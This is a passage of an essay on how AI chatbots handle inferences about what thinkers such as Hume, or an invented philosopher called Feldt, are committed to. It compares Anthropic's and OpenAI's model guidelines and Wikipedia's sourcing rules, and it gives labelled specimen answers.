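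One of Anthropic's rules could make accurate attribution harder. Claude may not reproduce passages from books and articles "in whole or in part", and the exception for works published before 1929 covers only song lyrics and poems. Anthropic presumably wants to avoid copyright trouble, but read literally, the rule would prevent Claude from quoting the sentence of the *Treatise* that a reader needs to check Claude's paraphrase.

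In January 2026 Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude, a longer statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. The company wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms that people who hold it would recognise and endorse, which is close to Caplan's ideological Turing test. The constitution's honesty standards cover sincere assertions, so Claude does not count as lying when it argues a side or plays a role the user has set up.

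OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

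In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to present the strongest arguments for each significant position. The facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased", so a hostile question about Hume should get the same facts as an admiring one. Hostile questions about thinkers often contain false or unsupported premises, and an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle these, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

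OpenAI also gave an example in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer separates what reports suggest from what might also be true, and adds that neither company has confirmed a reason.

Anthropic's prompt has no rule about conclusions that a thinker has disowned. OpenAI has a general default that would often apply, under which models should not mislead users by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A model would break this rule if it repeated the charge against Hume and withheld his 1754 denial, but it might not if it had never looked for the denial.

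In a passage of its new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model may help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This principle fits thinkers just as well. Even if a model is right that Hume would have accepted some conclusion if he had heard the argument for it, he never actually accepted it.

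These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is partly a target and that training can teach a model behaviour that conflicts with it.

### Wikipedia and the philosophy journals

Wikipedia's editors decided long before chatbots existed not to publish their own inferences. Their rule on *original synthesis* forbids combining sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of the sources states. The policy gives the example of two true facts, that the United Nations aims to keep the peace and that the world has had 160 wars since its founding. Joining them with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has done well, and neither conclusion has a source. The policy does allow routine arithmetic, so an article could say that a hall with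 37 rows of 43 seats has 1,591 seats.

The rules on living people are stricter. Editors must remove poorly sourced contentious claims without waiting for a discussion. If a public figure has denied an allegation, the article should report the denial too. Editors also may not place a living person in a category for a religion unless she has publicly identified with it, so they can't list her as an atheist even if they have proved from her essays that she must be one.

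Wikipedia has a good reason for this caution, which is more practical than logical. Anyone can edit it, usually under a pseudonym, so two editors who disagree about whether an argument is valid have no one to settle the disagreement, but they can at least check whether a source makes the argument.

Academic philosophers often publish unwelcome inferences about one another's views. H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man, and argued that utilitarianism would require him to do it. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, granted in 1973 that in an extreme enough case it would. But McCloskey had described Smart as "happy" to adopt this solution, and Smart protested, "Even in my most utilitarian moods I am not happy about this consequence". McCloskey's inference was correct, and Smart accepted it, but the word "happy" misrepresented how Smart felt about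 it.

Smart could correct the adjective in print, where McCloskey's readers might see the correction. A philosopher discussed in a private chatbot conversation never learns what the chatbot said, so the model itself has to include any protest like Smart's that the answer needs.

### Declining

The most cautious policy is to refuse to say what a thinker's views imply. The argument for it is that a false attribution can harm the thinker and mislead readers, and a model can't guarantee that its inference is sound or that readers will remember the model drew it. A further premise is that readers who want to know what follows from Hume's views can read his work instead.

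The last premise is doubtful. Someone who asks why Hume made the ridiculous claim that things pop into existence already believes something false about him, and is unlikely to correct it by reading the *Treatise*. Refusing to answer leaves the mistake in place and may seem to confirm it. OpenAI makes a similar point about polarising topics, calling a refusal to discuss them "itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) adds that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

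A model can't guarantee that its extrapolation of a thinker's views is accurate. But it can't guarantee that its summary of Hume is accurate either, and nobody thinks it should therefore refuse to summarise him. Refusing all extrapolation would also block useful criticism like Russell's letter to Frege.

Even if limited to serious accusations against living people, refusals would withhold a person's denial when she most needs someone to state it. If a user believes that Feldt, the invented philosopher who trains judges, wants to convict the innocent, a one-sentence correction helps Feldt more than "I can't discuss that".

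Refusal is sensible in narrower cases. When a user demands a one-word answer about a complex or contested figure, Anthropic lets Claude decline to give one and explain why. Claude could reasonably do this if asked "Did Hume deny causation, yes or no?", because many readers would take "no" to mean that he thought we could prove that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. A model should also decline to guess at a thinker's secret beliefs when it has no evidence of them.

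### Reporting only

A developer could instead adopt something like Wikipedia's rule against original research, so that the model states only what the thinker said and what named critics have said in reply. The argument is that readers can check a report against its source, which they can't do with an inference nobody has published. The argument also holds that if a consequence of the thinker's views matters, some critic has probably pointed it out already, so the model can report what the critic said and the reader loses very little.

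That last step works for Hume, who has had critics for nearly three centuries, but not for a little-known living writer or a question that nobody asked until last week. Supporters of the policy can reply that the honest answer is then "nobody has written about this". That would be true, but it doesn't help a user who asked what follows, when the model could have worked it out.

Readers can also check an unpublished inference if the answer quotes its premises and writes out each step. Supporters of reporting have a stronger objection, which is that most readers can't spot a bad step and a model can write a plausible argument for almost any conclusion. This is a serious worry. A model can reduce it by naming the premise the thinker would be most likely to reject, because a reader who can't assess a whole argument may still be able to judge one claim. But a model that misjudges the argument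 may also name the wrong premise.

Even reporting involves inference, as the sentence about the UN shows. A model that reports Hume's accusers at length and his reply in half a line leads the reader to a conclusion without stating it.

### Deriving in the model's own name

Under this policy, the model says what it thinks follows, sets out the premises and states any disavowal. The case for it is as follows:

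1. Whether a conclusion follows from certain claims depends on the claims, and not on who made them.
2. Anyone can therefore work it out without claiming to know what the thinker believes.
3. If the answer separates the thinker's premises from the added ones and includes the thinker's denial, the reader can see which claims are the thinker's.
4. Such an answer gives the user the criticism they asked for without misreporting anybody.

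Under the first premise, thinkers still have authority over what they meant, so the model should quote their important words and use any explanation they gave of those words.

The third premise is weaker, because some readers forget who drew an inference or overlook the label. Writing "Feldt's principle seems to allow it" instead of "Feldt would allow it" helps. But no wording will work on everyone, so the model should take more care as the accusation gets worse. Feldt may be annoyed if the model wrongly infers that her principle favours longer sentences for fraud, but she could lose her job if readers believe that she would convict the innocent.

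A conditional such as "If these two claims are true, so is this one" can be correct even if nobody accepts any of the claims. This answers another objection, that a model can't speak in its own name because perhaps nobody at the company has ever considered the conclusion. Conditionals also suit developers who don't want their models to take sides. OpenAI asks its models to discuss most moral questions without taking a stance, and a model can say what a theory of punishment implies without saying whether the theory is true.

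The policy only partly solves the problem of scale. A model can repeat one bad inference in many private conversations, until people widely accept it as something Hume implied. Mentioning a rival interpretation in the answer helps, but is a poor substitute for the public argument that a scholar's mistake would start.

A model could also draw every inference correctly and still be unfair, if it looked for embarrassing implications only in the theories it had learned to treat as suspect. Feldt's opponents include philosophers who think the guilty deserve punishment whatever the consequences. That view seems to imply punishing people even when it does nobody any good. A model that would point out the embarrassing implications of Feldt's view should do the same for theirs.

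### Simulating freely

Philosophers have invented speeches for other people since Plato did so for Socrates, and students often learn more from a lively argument than from a careful summary. A defender of free simulation can add that nobody is deceived, because the user asked for a performance and knows it is one.

The user knows, but someone who reads a copy of the speech may not. The defender can fairly blame the person who removed the context, but the company can foresee the copying and could put a label inside the text with almost no effort.

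A user who knows that the speech is invented still can't tell which of its opinions the thinker actually held. Plato knew Socrates personally, and scholars still disagree about which views in the dialogues were Socrates's own. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Hume gave his arguments to three invented characters, Philo, Cleanthes and Demea, rather than to a real person. Readers still argue about which of them speaks for Hume, but nobody takes Philo for a real person who held these views.

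Living people can also object, as Julia Angwin did to Grammarly, that nobody asked them.

### Choosing a default

Feldt's interest in being represented correctly is an interest in people knowing what she holds and what she denies. That doesn't favour reporting her views over deriving their consequences. She has no comparable interest in keeping people from noticing a problem with her principle, since a philosopher who publishes a principle invites people to look for problems with it.

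A student writing an essay on Hume relies mainly on what the model says Hume believed, while someone deciding whether to accept Hume's view relies mainly on the argument. A model often can't tell which of them is asking, but it can serve both by first reporting what Hume said and then deriving what follows from it. A student who stops reading after two sentences will still have read an accurate account of Hume's view.

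So the third policy is the best default for a question about implications. A model should fall back to reporting if it can't find the text that states the premises, or if the conclusion is damaging and depends on a premise that the thinker may well reject. It should also only report when the question is about what somebody believed.

### Two specimen answers

Both answers below are invented. The first is a reply to a user who asks, "Does Hume's account of causation logically imply that things can begin to exist without a cause?"

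| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "It implies that this would involve no contradiction, but not that it ever happens." | Answers at once, and separates two meanings of "can". |
| "Hume himself denied the stronger claim: in 1754 he wrote that he had 'never asserted so absurd a Proposition'." | Gives the disavowal, with its date, before any inference. |
| "He argued in the *Treatise* that nobody can prove that every beginning has a cause, because we can picture a thing beginning without picturing a cause." | Reports his view and his reason for it, and names the book. |
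| "He also wrote that whatever we conceive is possible, 'at least in a metaphysical sense'." | Quotes the second premise with its qualification. |
| "I would conclude from those two claims that an uncaused beginning is possible in that sense." | Draws the inference in the model's own name and keeps the qualification. |
| "Mary Shepherd, a later critic, thought the principle could be proved, so she would have to reject one of them." | Shows the reader where to disagree. |

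A model could tell a user who wants one line, "No. Hume argued that nobody can prove the principle, but he called it absurd to say that things might arise without causes." This version omits the derivation because its premises don't fit in one line.

A bad answer can be just as short: "Yes, Hume's philosophy means things can pop into existence uncaused, though he was too timid to say so." This omits the qualification about possibility and invents a motive, timidity, to explain away Hume's denial.

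The second user asks, "Doesn't Nora Feldt's theory mean we should convict innocent people?"

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Feldt rejects that: she argues that courts should never knowingly convict an innocent person, because the public would stop trusting them." | Corrects the question first, and gives her reason as well as her denial. |
| "A critic could still press her, because her general principle is that a punishment is right whenever it prevents more harm than it causes." | States her premise. It says "could" because the model has no actual critic to name. |
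| "Suppose a wrongful conviction would stop a deadly riot, and nobody would ever find out." | Puts the added facts in the open. |
| "If her principle applies to single cases, it seems to count that conviction as right." | Makes the inference about the principle, and states the added rule as a condition. |
| "She might answer that it applies only to the rules courts follow, or that no court could count on such secrecy." | Names the weakest premises and gives her a reply. |
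| "I haven't found anything she has written about such a case." | Reports her silence without treating it as agreement. |

The replies suggested for Feldt are respectable. In 1955 the American philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarian reasons can justify a practice, such as punishment, without justifying every useful departure from it. He thought an institution with the power to frame innocent people would be too dangerous to set up. Feldt could also say that convicting an innocent person isn't punishment at all, because punishment is by definition for an offence. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "definitional stop" and thought it dodged the question. The specimen leaves out this last reply because an answer that lists every possible defence becomes too long to read.

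If the user then asks what Feldt secretly thinks, the model can reply that it has no evidence that her private view differs from her published one.

### A speech, a satire and an attack

A request for creative or one-sided writing changes what the reader expects. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user who asks for a speech in Hume's voice hasn't explicitly asked the model to change his opinions, so the model can invent the wording but should take the arguments from his books and letters.

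A speech has no place for a list of premises, so the label has to go above it: "Imagined speech. The arguments come from the *Treatise* and the 1754 letter; the wording is invented." The speech can attribute the inference that Hume disowned to an opponent. For example, the invented Hume might complain, "Mr Stewart tells me that I have abolished causes. I have abolished only a bad proof." If the user wants the invented Hume to confess that things arise from nothing, the label should add that the real Hume denied this.

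In Feldt's case, the model can leave out her name and write a speech that a defender of her principle might give. The user gets the same arguments, and nobody can later quote the speech as hers. This also fits Anthropic's rule about real public figures better than an imitation would.

Satire depends on exaggeration, so it doesn't have to be faithful to the record. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants fake government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies them because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The danger is a joke that sounds like something the target would say, such as "Feldt admits a few innocent people may have to go to prison". That line isn't funny, and a reader could easily believe it. A sketch about a Department of Riot Prevention that convicts citizens by lottery mocks the same inference without attributing any statement to her.

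Using an invented character doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Candide* (1759), Voltaire mocked the optimism of Leibniz and his followers through Dr Pangloss, who insists after every disaster that all is for the best. Leibniz had argued that this is the best world God could have made as a whole, which doesn't mean that each disaster is good for the people it harms. Many readers know Leibniz's view only from Pangloss. Voltaire was entitled to write the book, but a model explaining Leibniz should not rely on it for his views.

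An attack piece is different because its readers take it as fact. OpenAI generally wants its models to argue from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and its example is a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader. An article against Feldt can be harsh and can leave out the best defences of her view. It shouldn't leave out her denial or turn "implies" into "says", because the reader would then believe something false about her.

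Accurate criticism can still be forceful. "Feldt promises that courts will never knowingly convict the innocent, but her own principle can't guarantee that" is more damaging than "Feldt wants innocent people in prison", and harder for her to answer, because it uses her promise as evidence that her views conflict.

If the user insists on the false sentence, the model should refuse to write it and offer the accurate one. OpenAI's October 2025 rule against misleading people covers third parties, but its weakness is that it is a default, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI does warn that using the output to mislead others may break its usage policies. A user can reasonably waive a protection that exists for the user's own benefit, but this one protects Feldt and the article's readers from the false claim that she wants innocent people in prison, and they aren't in the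 conversation to waive it.
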